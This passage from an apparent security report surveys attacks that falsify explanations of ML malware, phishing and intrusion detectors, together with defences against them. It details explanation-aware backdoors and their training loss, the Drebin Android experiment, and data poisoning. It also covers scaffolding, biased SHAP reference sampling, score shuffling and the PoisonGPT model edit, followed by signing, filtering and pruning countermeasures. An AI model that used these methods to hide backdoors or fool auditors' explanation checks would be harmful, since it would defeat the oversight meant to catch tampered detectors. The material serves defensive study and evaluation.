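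Noppel describes an earlier method that changes the explanations of chosen records by surrounding them with poisoned neighbours, which he says is resource-intensive and limited to a few records. He also reports an attempt, in a master's thesis, to plant a backdoor that affects explanations. The attacker adjusted every batch, a small group of examples the model processes together during training, for about 100 steps until ordinary training on it would push the model towards the false explanations. All labels stayed correct, but the attacker had to alter the entire dataset.

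The attack worked in some settings, but using a different model of graphics card or changing the order of the batches prevented it. Randomly varying the training examples also made it much less effective. Noppel names no security dataset for the experiment, so it provides little evidence about malware. Still, a vendor can shuffle training data with almost no effort, and should use an order that the data's supplier can't predict.

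Falsifying explanations through training data alone is generally difficult. Attackers can more easily change the model directly, or poison the data to control the decision and then adjust each input to disguise the reason. However, some developers train models on examples annotated with "correct" explanations, to teach the model which features deserve attention. Anyone who can edit those annotations can influence explanations without the optimisation otherwise required, so the annotations need the same protection as labels.

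### Access, origin and signatures

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which covers much of the basic protection. It recommends access controls, records of where data came from, and digital signatures on trusted versions of the data. The advice is for AI systems in general, and the argument for these controls is based on how they work, not on trials with detectors trained on poisoned data.

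Restricting write access stops an intruder or a careless employee from altering stored files and labels. It doesn't stop poisoned files from being submitted normally, since a scanning service accepts files from strangers. The vendor should therefore hold new submissions in a separate area and let only an approved process move them into the training set. If the log records an unapproved change, the control has failed.

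Each file's record of origin should include who submitted it, when, by which route, and which engines supplied the label. These records wouldn't have blocked the VirusTotal mutants, but they make a burst of similar uploads easy to find. The vendor can also use them to identify what to delete later. Limiting how much one source may contribute helps against bulk poisoning, but much less against five copies of TikTok, particularly if each comes from a new account.

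To sign a dataset version, the vendor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one label, and signs it with a private key. The training program recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match. The hash has to cover the files, labels, extracted features and any annotated explanations, and people who can edit the data shouldn't hold the key. A signature proves that the data hasn't changed since signing, but it doesn't detect data that was poisoned before then.

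### Checking labels and filtering outliers

Cross-checking a label requires evidence other than the antivirus votes that produced it. An analyst can run the file in a sandbox, or compare an app with the developer's original. The second check would catch many of Lan and colleagues' altered apps, because repackaging an app breaks the developer's digital signature. Counting more votes helps less than it seems to, because the votes of thirteen engines that all recognise the same 55-byte image aren't independent. No label check will catch the files in Severi and colleagues' attack, because those files are correctly labelled.

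An automated check can compare each file's label with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. Lan and colleagues tested one such filter, Deep k-NN, against 100 altered copies of TikTok. The copies were one another's neighbours and all had the same wrong label, so their labels matched when compared. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tree-based detector still wrongly flagged TikTok in every run. With another set of features and the stricter alarm setting, the filter stopped the attack, but the detector then caught only 12.7% to 15.2% of malware, down from 62.6%, a drop few vendors would accept.

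Outlier filters look for unusual records whatever their labels. Severi and colleagues tried three of them on EMBER after planting 6,000 poisoned files. The best, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags records that end up alone after few splits. These are its results for the tree-based model, with the attacker restricted to 17 editable features:

| How the attacker chose the trigger | Triggered malware caught before filtering | Caught after filtering | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed by mistake |
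|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent selection, rare values | 59.4% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Independent selection, weakly aligned values | 55.8% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Combined selection | 83.2% | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |

The filter removes every poisoned file in the first two rows and almost none in the third, combined selection. Filtering still helps, because combined selection is also the weakest attack in the table, so an attacker must give up much of the attack's effect to evade the filter.

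The filter's good results depend on using only the 32 most important features. With all 2,351, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. The defender must therefore guess correctly which features the attacker used. Deleting 11,000 harmless files is also a problem, because rare but legitimate software looks like an outlier, and a detector that was not trained on such software may raise false alarms on it. A rise in false alarms on niche programs after filtering is a reason to inspect what the filter removed.

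### Retraining from a trusted copy

If poisoned records get into the training data, the vendor needs a version of the dataset from before the attack. Restoring a version that is several months old removes the new malware collected since then, so it is better to add back later records whose origin still looks sound. The vendor should then train a new model from scratch, because further training of the poisoned one may leave the backdoor in place.

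One way to check the result is to put the suspected trigger into known malware and compare how the old and new models classify it. If the new model also lets the malware through, either the "trusted" copy already contained poisoned data or the vendor added some back. Without records of where the data came from, there is then little to do except try older and older versions.

### Hiding the most important features from outsiders

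A vendor can also make the trigger harder to choose. In *XRand*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022) consider a cloud malware detector that returns a SHAP explanation for every file and trains on files its users submit. An attacker can send many files, add up the explanations and find the features that most suggest harmless software. XRand falsifies just enough of each explanation to make the total unreliable.

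XRand first adds up the explanations for the vendor's own data and ranks the features. Each of the top *k* features then randomly keeps its place or swaps with one of the next τ features, with a preference for swaps that do little harm to the explanation's accuracy. When a user asks for an explanation, XRand adjusts the SHAP values as little as possible to fit the new order. It draws the swaps only once, so an attacker can't average them away by repeating queries.

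The method borrows its guarantee from local differential privacy, which limits how much an output reveals about the input behind it. For any two inputs x and x′ and any output O:

Pr[A(x) = O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) = O]

A smaller ε gives more protection. Under the paper's formula, each top feature stays in place only about 2% of the time when *k* = 10, τ = 50, a total budget of ε = 1 is shared equally, and all swaps do equal harm.

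On EMBER, with 1% of the training data poisoned, XRand cut the attack's success against a tree-based model from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. Against a neural network, success fell to 5.3% at the looser setting of ε = 10. These are strong results on security data, but they depend on the attacker learning about the model from the altered explanations. Severi and colleagues' attacker could instead compute SHAP values on a substitute model, and a trigger chosen that way still cut detection of triggered malware by about 82% in one experiment. XRand doesn't prevent that kind of attack, and it doesn't remove poison already in the data.

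Nguyen and colleagues also report that the altered explanations remain about as faithful as the originals. Their test erases the top 20% of features, roughly 470, and measures how much the score changes. Swaps among the first 60 places will barely affect this test, but an analyst who reads only the first five reasons could get a noticeably different list. The vendor should keep the true explanation for its own investigators and give the altered one only to outsiders.

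### Filters that rely on explanations

Since a trigger may show up in explanations, they can be used to help clean training data. One method that Noppel discusses explains every training example, groups similar explanations and looks for groups that depend on something irrelevant. It can find accidental flaws in a dataset, such as a pattern that makes a model rely on the time of day. It is less reliable against an attacker, who may have falsified the explanations that the method uses.

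Two image filters have already failed in this way. SentiNet uses explanations to locate a trigger in an incoming picture, and Februus cuts out the region the explanation marks as most important and paints over it. Noppel bypassed both with backdoors that made the explanation point elsewhere. Those attacks changed the model itself and targeted pictures arriving at a finished system, not training data. It is still unclear whether poisoned data alone can fool an explanation-based cleaning tool, though the fragile experiment in the master's thesis suggests it would be hard.

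A vendor can make it harder still by computing explanations with a separate model trained only on data from sources it trusts. A suspicious explanation is then a good reason to send a file to an analyst, but a normal-looking one shouldn't be enough to admit a file that failed another check.

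## Checking that the model has not been altered

Even if the training data is clean, someone could change the model's weights after training, whether on the vendor's server, during a download or on the customer's machine. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the files change hands at least once.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

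The hashes and signatures that protect a training set work for a model too. Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer have built free software for this. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced it in April 2025. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a standard format for the signatures. The process has five steps:

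1. The vendor's signing program computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the vendor's private key and saves the result in a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. The customer's program hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.
5. It uses the vendor's public key to check that this is the manifest the vendor signed.

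If someone changes the weight for "young domain" in the phishing model from 2.0 to 0.2, the hash no longer matches and step 4 fails. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, step 5 fails, because signing a new manifest requires the private key. In either case, the customer's program should refuse to load the model.

One manifest can cover weights, configuration files and datasets. For an explainable detector, it should also cover the explainer's code, settings and reference data.

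The customer also has to know whose signature to expect. A vendor can sign with a certificate, a plain key pair, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a verification command in which the user enters the expected identity and the provider that confirms it. A user who enters the wrong identity may accept a stranger's valid signature. This is a realistic mistake. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers edited a public language model to state a falsehood and uploaded it under a misspelling of the original developer's name. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever signed it. Signatures on old versions remain valid, so the customer should also record which version it expects. Otherwise, an attacker can substitute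 an older one with a known weakness.

Google also warned that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model, and recommended adding provenance records in a format called SLSA. A provenance record describes how the model was built, including details such as the code, dataset version and computer system used. A customer could use it to check that the vendor trained the model on the same dataset the vendor had signed. In June 2025 the OpenSSF format didn't yet include such details. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training data sources, model versions and hardware, working with an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI. The group's own paper, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), gives tamper-proof records of this kind as its goal. A provenance record is only as reliable as the system that writes it, so a dishonest vendor could falsify a record that its staff fill in by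 hand.

There is little evidence of adoption. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, from which developers download models, is adopting the format. Both companies help lead the project, so this is weak evidence of whether vendors of security products sign their models.

### Model files that can run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python, the main language for machine learning, has a built-in storage format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function available on the computer. Loading the file runs the steps, so an attacker can add one that downloads malware as soon as an analyst loads the model. According to Python's documentation, users should load only pickle files they trust. Developers often save tree-based models in this format, so the problem affects malware and intrusion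 detectors as well as large neural networks.

Safer formats, such as safetensors, hold only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the customer's software has to supply the code that uses them. If a vendor offers only pickle files, the customer should first verify the signature, which doesn't run the file, then scan the file and open it on an isolated machine. Signed files need scanning too, because a dishonest vendor, or an intruder with the vendor's key, can sign a malicious file.

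Saving a model in a safe file format doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights, which a file scanner cannot distinguish from unaltered ones.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key or login signed these exact files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a verified model as "exactly what was intended by its creators". A model whose creators deliberately included a backdoor would therefore still pass verification.

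Signing therefore protects against only some of the attackers in the threat table. It protects against someone who alters the files on a download server or the customer's machine without having the signing key. It does not protect against a dishonest vendor, an intruder who alters the model before the vendor signs it, or someone who poisoned the training data. Customers who use the detector as a cloud service never receive the files, so they cannot check the signature and would need some other proof of which model computed the answers.

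A model signed with a stolen key still passes the customer's signature check. The vendor may notice the theft if it uses Sigstore's public log, where it can look for signatures it never made.

### Training a backdoor that controls the explanation

To remove the clue that an ordinary backdoor leaves in its explanations, Noppel gives training a second goal. The attacker starts with a well-trained, honest model, adds the trigger to copies of some training files, and trains the model further on a mixture of clean and triggered files. For each file xᵢ with label yᵢ, the training minimises

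L = (1 − λ) × L_CE(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + λ × d(h_θ(xᵢ), rᵢ)

The first part is the decision loss, which is high when the model with weights θ gives the wrong label. The second is the explanation loss, where h_θ(xᵢ) is the explanation of the model's current decision, rᵢ is the explanation the attacker wants, and d measures the distance between them. The attacker sets λ between 0 and 1 to decide how much the explanation matters. The choice of label and explanation determines the kind of attack:

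| Training file | Label | Explanation the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | True | The honest model's |
| Triggered, prediction-preserving | True | A false one |
| Triggered, dual | False | A false one |
| Triggered, explanation-preserving | False | The honest model's, for the same file without the trigger |

Suppose λ is 0.8. A model with an ordinary backdoor might have a decision loss of 0.01 on a triggered file but an explanation loss of 0.90, because the explanation points to the trigger. Its total loss is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.722. A second model might give the false label a slightly lower probability, with a decision loss of 0.05, but produce nearly the desired explanation, with an explanation loss of 0.02. Its total loss is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.026. Training reduces the total loss, so it moves the weights towards the second model.

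This is possible because the decision depends on how high the score is, while a gradient-based explanation depends on how steeply the score changes nearby. A large network has enough weights for an attacker to adjust one without much effect on the other. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which consists of two straight lines, but training on a gradient requires a curve. Noppel therefore replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation during the attack and restores it afterwards, so the finished model has the structure the customer expects.

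An attacker may not need to specify a whole false explanation. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, penalise only the gradients of the trigger's features. They tested this on four tabular datasets, including one on payment fraud. The trigger's attribution fell below 0.02 while the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, even though the simulated auditor had full access to the weights. In their illustration, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.41 to an unusual payment amount in an ordinary backdoored model. After the attack, it assigns 0.00 to the amount, 0.22 to the card and 0.19 to the distance. Because Integrated Gradients values have a fixed sum, the attribution that the trigger loses must go to other features. None of the datasets concerns malware or network traffic, but tabular records are closer to a detector's features than photographs are.

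Models that are interpretable by design can have the same weakness if they are neural networks. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes backdoors in image networks that explain a decision by comparing the picture with learned examples, called prototypes. When a picture contains the trigger, the attacker can make the comparisons misleading or leave them unchanged. A nine-node decision tree would be much harder to corrupt unnoticed, because a person can read all of it.

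### The Android malware experiment

Noppel tried the dual attack on Drebin, a detector that examines an Android app without running it and lists its permissions, function calls and web addresses. The dataset contains 116,993 harmless apps and 12,735 malicious ones. Noppel trained the model on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, because a real detector must also classify apps newer than its training data. The model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the explainer used the plain gradient of the score.

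The trigger was the ten web addresses that appeared least often in the training data. Anyone can add them to an app without breaking it, and since Drebin never visits them, they don't have to work. For the false explanation, Noppel chose the ten most common features of harmless apps. He set λ to 0.8, made five passes through the data and repeated the attack ten times.

In the results, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of malware caught, and F1 combines the two.

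| Measure | Honest model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| F1, clean apps | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision, clean apps | 0.659 | 0.574 |
| Recall, clean apps | 0.700 | 0.810 |
| Recall, apps with the trigger | 0.702 | 0.000 |
| Top-ten features shared with the honest model's explanation, clean apps | – | 0.883 |
| Top-ten features shared with the attacker's explanation, apps with the trigger | – | 0.999 |

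The altered model accepted every malicious app that carried the trigger, and the ten features it ranked highest were almost always the ten the attacker had chosen. The web addresses used as the trigger had no effect on the unaltered model. For one malicious app, the explanation without the trigger began with the permission to draw windows over other apps. With the trigger, it listed items that almost any app has, such as internet access and an entry in the phone's menu. An analyst who checked why the detector had cleared this app would find plausible reasons.

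The two models have nearly equal F1 scores but behave differently. For every 1,000 malicious apps in the clean test, the unaltered model catches 700 and raises about 360 false alarms, while the altered one catches 810 and raises about 600. Noppel attributes the change to a bias towards classifying apps as harmless, but the altered model raises more alarms. A customer replacing an earlier version might notice the extra alarms. F1 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and a real attacker could repeat the training and deliver the least suspicious result.

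This is direct evidence from security data that one model can hide both an attack and the reason for it, but the experiment is narrow. It tested one neural network and one explainer on apps that are about ten years old, and even the unmanipulated model missed 30% of the malware. The attack, from a 2023 paper by Noppel and two colleagues, assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process. It cannot be used to train tree-based detectors, which have no gradients, and attacking LIME and SHAP requires a different method, called Makrut.

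### Defences that rely on the explanation

SentiNet and Februus, the image filters that use explanations to find a trigger, fail when the explanation highlights a different part of the image. Noppel measured this effect using an explanation-preserving backdoor on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The explanations came from GradCAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most affect the decision.

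SentiNet computes explanations for a picture's predicted class and a few other likely ones, cuts out the highlighted region, and pastes it onto pictures known to be clean. If the region contains a trigger, the model's prediction will change for most of those pictures. SentiNet also pastes random noise of the same shape to measure how much of the effect comes from covering part of a picture. With an ordinary backdoor, the cut-out overlapped the trigger with a score of 0.71, and a classifier using SentiNet's measurements distinguished triggered from clean pictures 99% of the time. With the explanation-aware backdoor, the overlap score was at most 0.01, and the classifier was right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

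Februus, which paints over the highlighted region, failed just as clearly.

| Backdoor | Attack success before Februus | After Februus | Accuracy on clean pictures before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 6.3% | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Explanation-aware | 99.9% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 84.0% |

Februus reduced accuracy by about seven points in both cases. Against the explanation-aware backdoor, it painted over a harmless part of the picture and left the trigger in place. A similar filter for Android apps would delete the permissions and function calls at the top of the false list and leave the ten web addresses.

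*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a more recent method, which audits text classifiers by asking the model for a short reason and checking whether that reason is still based on the text. If the attacker also controls the explanation, a further check tests whether the quoted evidence supports the label by itself and whether different parts of the text lead to the same decision. This restored some of the lost detection, but an attacker who adapts to the audit keeps an advantage.

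### Countermeasures and attackers who expect them

A countermeasure that works against a published attack may fail once the attacker trains the model to evade it. For most available countermeasures, researchers either haven't tested this or have found that the attacker succeeds.

| Countermeasure | Tested on | Tested against an attacker who expected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several explainers, or one chosen at random | Images | Yes, and the attacker won |
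| Noise added to the input | Images | No, but it already failed against the ordinary attack |
| Smoothed explanations | Images | Yes, and the attacker won |
| Fine-pruning | Images | Only for backdoors that change decisions |
| Replacing normalisation layers | Images | No |
| Cutting the trigger's paths | Network traffic | No |

A model trained to fool one explainer usually doesn't fool another. When Noppel trained a model to make GradCAM show a chosen shape, the distance between the explanation and that shape was 0.043 for GradCAM and 2.315 for the plain gradient. A customer could therefore compare explainers, or pick one at random for each alert. But Noppel also trained a single model against three explainers at once, and it fooled all three. He doubts that an attacker could cover every explainer in practice, so it helps if the customer keeps its choice secret from the vendor. Disagreement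 between explainers would be the warning sign, but explainers often disagree about unaltered models too.

**Noise and smoothing.** In Noppel's test, random noise strong enough to disrupt the trigger also made the model useless. Accuracy on clean pictures began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the backdoor kept working until 2.5. SmoothGrad instead uses noise to smooth the explanation. It averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of the input, which takes about 50 times as long as explaining the input once. This slightly weakened a backdoor built for the plain gradient, but the backdoor worked as well as before when Noppel included SmoothGrad in the attacker's training.

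Removing noise from the input is no more reliable. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, planted backdoors that changed only the explanation. On chest X-rays, denoising cut the success rate of one targeted attack from 94.0% to 15.7%, but it also reduced diagnostic performance, and one untargeted attack still succeeded 73.7% of the time. On photographs of birds, where the trigger was a popular photo filter, denoising didn't help at all.

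A backdoor may use neurons that are barely active on normal inputs. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a defence that runs clean examples through the network, records how active each neuron is, and removes the least active ones. When pruning stopped after accuracy had dropped by about four percentage points, the backdoor success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% in traffic-sign recognition. To counter attackers who prepare for pruning, the paper adds further training on clean data.

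Those backdoors changed the decision, but Fang and Choromanska tested backdoors that changed only the explanation. When they applied fine-pruning, the false explanations persisted until the network had lost much of its accuracy, and in some cases pruning made the attack more successful. They also tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that switches many inputs to one class. It found none of the backdoors because they didn't change the class. How well fine-pruning works against a dual attack like the one on Android malware is still an open question, according to Noppel.

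*PBP* (2024), a related method from malware research, cleans a backdoored malware classifier by training it further on a small trusted dataset. Reusing part of the original training data usually improved the result, but the method became about half as effective when one class made up less than 1% of the trusted data. A company that plans to clean a purchased detector should therefore keep enough verified examples of both harmless and malicious files. *PBP* deals with backdoors that affect a model's decisions, so a good result doesn't show that the model's explanations are sound again.

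**Replacing normalisation layers.** Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, designed a defence specifically for explanation-aware backdoors. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In use, such a layer subtracts a stored average, divides by a stored measure of spread, then multiplies by one learned number, γ, and adds another, β. The team found that an attack tends to settle in γ and β. The customer therefore replaces each layer with one that has no learned numbers and calculates the average and spread from the current batch of pictures:

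new signal = (signal − batch average) / √(batch variance + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The defence requires no retraining. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of dual attacks from 100% to between 1% and 10%, and of explanation-preserving attacks to 6% or less. It also brought explanations much closer to those of the unaltered model. Results were similar on a set of traffic signs, except that an explanation-preserving attack built for the plain gradient still succeeded 57% of the time. The method works best on batches of more than five pictures, which is inconvenient for a detector that classifies files as they arrive.

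These are the best results for any countermeasure against explanation-aware backdoors, but nobody has shown that they would hold against an attacker who expects the defence. Kadir and colleagues' experiments suggest that such an attacker could use a network without batch normalisation layers. When they attacked networks of this kind, the backdoor changed the decision every time, and the defence has nothing to replace in them. They argue that an attacker who leaves the layers in place but avoids using them would lose accuracy and be noticed. A customer could therefore insist on a network that contains the layers, but tree-based detectors don't have them.

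**Cutting the trigger's paths.** In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tested one method on security data. They planted a backdoor in a network intrusion detector by poisoning its training data, which has about 1.9 million records of network connections with 121 features each. The trigger was a particular value of "time to live", a number in each packet that limits how far the packet can travel and that an attacker can set freely.

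To find the backdoor, the team multiplies each feature's value by the gradient for that feature to get its contribution to the decision. A program groups records with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one. If a small group depends on one feature far more than the rest, an analyst looks at its records. Once the trigger is known, the program takes the connections from that feature to the first hidden layer and removes those that are active for triggered records but mostly inactive for clean ones. The team reports that this eliminated the backdoor without harming results on normal traffic, and again no retraining was needed.

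The method requires data that contains the trigger, and 1% of records was enough in the experiments. A company that trained its own detector may have such data, but the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't. Høyheim and colleagues also exclude attackers who change the weights directly. The contributions they calculate are a form of gradient explanation, and Kumar and Kasyap's attack reduces those gradients for the trigger. The attack would probably hide a trigger from this check as well, though neither team tested this.

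Høyheim and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that nobody can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. A customer who doesn't trust the vendor can avoid relying on the vendor's model by training its own on data it has checked, but few companies have enough malware samples to do this. A cheaper option is to run a second detector from an unrelated vendor and send files to an analyst when the two disagree, since a trigger planted in one model is unlikely to work in the other. The analyst will also see many disagreements that no backdoor caused, and the comparison misses the backdoor if both vendors trained on the same poisoned files.

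## Checking that the explanation is computed honestly

Even if a model is sound, someone can falsify its explanations while the system is running. In the threat table for the purchased malware detector, the dishonest vendor, an intruder at an honest vendor and the dishonest auditor could all do this. The simplest method is to overwrite the numbers before they reach the analyst. Another is to explain a more presentable substitute model instead of the real one. Noppel describes a version in which the operator trains several substitutes and explains the one whose output is closest to the real model's, so that the explanation fits the decision.

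A customer needs neither method if it runs the explainer on its own computers and asks the vendor's service only for scores, since LIME and SHAP need nothing else from the model. An attacker then has to make a genuine explainer give a false result by changing either the scores it receives or the reference data it uses.

### Giving artificial inputs different answers

LIME and SHAP test a model on made-up inputs, many of which look nothing like real ones. To explain the phishing link (1, 1, 0, 0), SHAP keeps some of its values and fills in the rest from the reference data. One result is (1, 1, 0, 1), the impossible site with a trusted certificate but no HTTPS. LIME often adds random noise to each feature, so it may generate a link with a "young domain" value of 0.37 when only 0 and 1 are possible. A service that receives such an input can infer that it probably came from an explainer.

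Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this clue into an attack called scaffolding. They wrapped the real model f in a program that also contains a harmless-looking model ψ and a detector for artificial inputs. The wrapper e answers as follows:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if it looks artificial

The detector is a random forest trained to tell real records from artificial copies, which were made the same way the explainer makes them. It sends real records to the real model and most of the explainer's copies to the harmless one, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless model.

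Slack and colleagues tested the wrapper on data about criminal reoffending, violent crime and credit risk, with real models that decided by race or gender alone. With LIME, a feature that the real model ignored ranked first for every record in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. With SHAP, the wrapper displaced race or gender from first place for 84% to 100% of records. Because SHAP values have a fixed sum, credit tends to spread over several features. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the wrapper succeeded against SHAP for only about 70% of records.

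The attack also makes the vendor's product return some verdicts the vendor did not intend. Against SHAP, the wrapper agreed with the real model on only 75% to 91% of real records, because the detector misclassified some of them as artificial. A malware vendor might not accept that many changed verdicts.

### Choosing convenient reference data

Whoever picks SHAP's reference data can change the explanation without touching the model. Suppose an attacker adds enough newly registered sites to raise the share of young domains in the reference data from 20% to 80%. The link's score is still 3.0, but the SHAP value for "young domain" drops from 2.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 to 2.0 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. That moves "young domain" from first place to third in the explanation, behind the missing certificate and the lack of HTTPS.

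| Feature | Honest average | Shapley value | Crude selection: average | Shapley value | Careful selection: average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young domain | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No HTTPS | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Long URL | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Trusted certificate | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average score of the reference data | 0.15 | | 1.35 | | 0.15 | |

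The values in the crude selection still add up correctly, because 3.0 − 1.35 = 1.65, but the jump in the average score might expose the attacker. A more careful attacker picks young sites that look safe in every other respect, so every reference site in the last two columns has HTTPS and a trusted certificate. The average score is back at 0.15, but "young domain" is still in third place.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, automated this. In their scenario, a company has to give an auditor a sample of its records so that the auditor can run SHAP. The company doesn't invent any records. It only adjusts the chance ωⱼ of including each real record j, by minimising

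β × Σⱼ ωⱼΦⱼ + λ × W

Φⱼ is the contribution, with record j as the reference, of the feature the company wants to hide, and β is +1 or −1, chosen so that lowering the sum brings the contribution closer to zero. W measures how much the scores of the chosen records, taken as a whole, differ from those of all records. A larger λ makes the selection less suspicious but hides the feature less well. The company then runs the tests the auditor is likely to use and discards settings that would be detected too often.

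In 46 attacks on four datasets about people, with samples of 200 records, this typically cut the hidden feature's contribution by about 90% on two datasets and by about half on the other two. It works on Shapley values that ignore correlations between features, the kind most explainers in the SHAP software compute. Laberge and colleagues expect the weakness to matter for security too, but didn't test it there.

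### Reordering the scores

Shapley values depend on average scores, and swapping two scores doesn't change their average. Suppose a vendor secretly favours links from one domain registrar, a company that sells web addresses. A customer submits two links together. The favoured link should score 3.0 and the other 0.5, but the vendor's software swaps the scores. The favoured link now triggers no alert, the other triggers a false one, and the average is still 1.75.

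SHAP measures the registrar's contribution by comparing average scores with and without knowledge of the registrar. The software swaps scores only when the registrars in a batch differ, and swapping doesn't change the average. The difference is therefore zero, so the registrar's exact Shapley value is zero even though the registrar controls the decision. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) proved this in general in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*. The attack needs no training data or retraining, so a reseller that hosts somebody else's model could carry it out.

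SHAP software usually estimates SHAP values, and the estimates can reveal reordering that the exact values would not. In a test on 500 university applications, the mildest reordering, which swaps neighbouring scores in one pass down the list, was barely visible in SHAP or LIME. More aggressive reordering was visible, especially in LIME. An attacker can make the reordering harder to detect by applying it to fewer scores. On credit data, reordering all the scores by gender made gender the top-ranked feature in 67.1% of SHAP explanations, but reordering only the top 15% reduced this to 1.7%.

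A customer can check for reordering by submitting the same link alone and then in several different batches. A model that does no reordering returns 3.0 every time. Yuan and Dasgupta expect consistency checks to help, but note that some systems are inconsistent by design. For example, if a SOC's tool ranks alerts by urgency, an alert's rank depends on what else is in the queue, so the customer should compare the underlying scores instead.

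### Six attacks on security data

These attacks come from research on lending, admissions and criminal justice. Mia and Pritom tried all three and three others on security data. They used four datasets: 235,795 web addresses for phishing detection, 216,352 programs for malware detection, 9,537 records for intrusion detection and 1,140 online shops, about half of them fraudulent. The models were a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and two neural networks, although some attacks work on only one of these. All six attacks were meant to change the explanation without changing the decision.

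| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reordering | The order of scores in a batch | Gentle swapping hid the chosen feature on every dataset and model | Phishing, boosted trees: use of HTTPS fell from second place to last |
| Scaffolding | Answers to artificial inputs | Hid the feature on every dataset and model | Online shops, neural network: "young domain" was always third in LIME's ranking, then dropped out of the top five |
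| Makrut | The model's weights | Hid the feature on every dataset, best where it had ranked first | Intrusion detection, neural network: average relevance of failed logins fell from 0.35 to 0.14 |
| Biased sampling | The reference data | Worked, but less strongly | Intrusion detection, logistic regression: the contribution of failed logins changed sign |
| "Data poisoning" | Numbers in the input, by a genetic search | Mostly failed | Malware, logistic regression: the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means no change |
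| "Black box" | The input, by small calculated changes | Mostly failed | Succeeded for 8% of the online shops tested and for nothing in the other datasets |

Makrut exploits the fact that LIME explains scores, while an analyst usually acts on alerts. Suppose a link scores 3.0 with a young domain and 1.0 with an older one, and the tool raises an alert at 2.0. An attacker could retrain the model to give 2.1 and 1.9 instead. The tool would still raise an alert only for the link with the young domain, but the apparent effect of a young domain would shrink from 2.0 to 0.2. Makrut does this across many inputs by adding a penalty during training whenever LIME's explanation differs from the one the attacker wants.

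In the intrusion test, Makrut moved failed logins from first place to third, but the detector's F1 score fell from 82.13% to 76.89%. A customer with labelled test data might notice that drop, but F1 hardly changed on the other three datasets, so there would be no such warning. One possible check is to run LIME on the yes-or-no alerts instead of the scores. If Makrut has left the decisions unchanged, it can't have changed this explanation either, though yes-or-no answers give LIME less information. Mia and Pritom instead suggest federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. They didn't test it, and it wouldn't stop a vendor from altering the finished model.

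Biased sampling worked best with the SHAP explainers for linear models and neural networks. With the tree-based and general-purpose versions, the hidden feature's importance stayed stable while other features changed unpredictably. Among the reordering attacks, only gentle swapping hid the feature in SHAP's explanations. More aggressive reordering of the scores left it visible, which agrees with Yuan and Dasgupta's results.

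The two failed attacks changed inputs. The black-box attack took nearly two hours for 50 online shops and 22 hours for 50 malware samples, and it produced impossible values such as fractional domain lengths. Its inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on Android malware. The gap may come from how Mia and Pritom reconstructed the attack rather than from any strength of the explainers.

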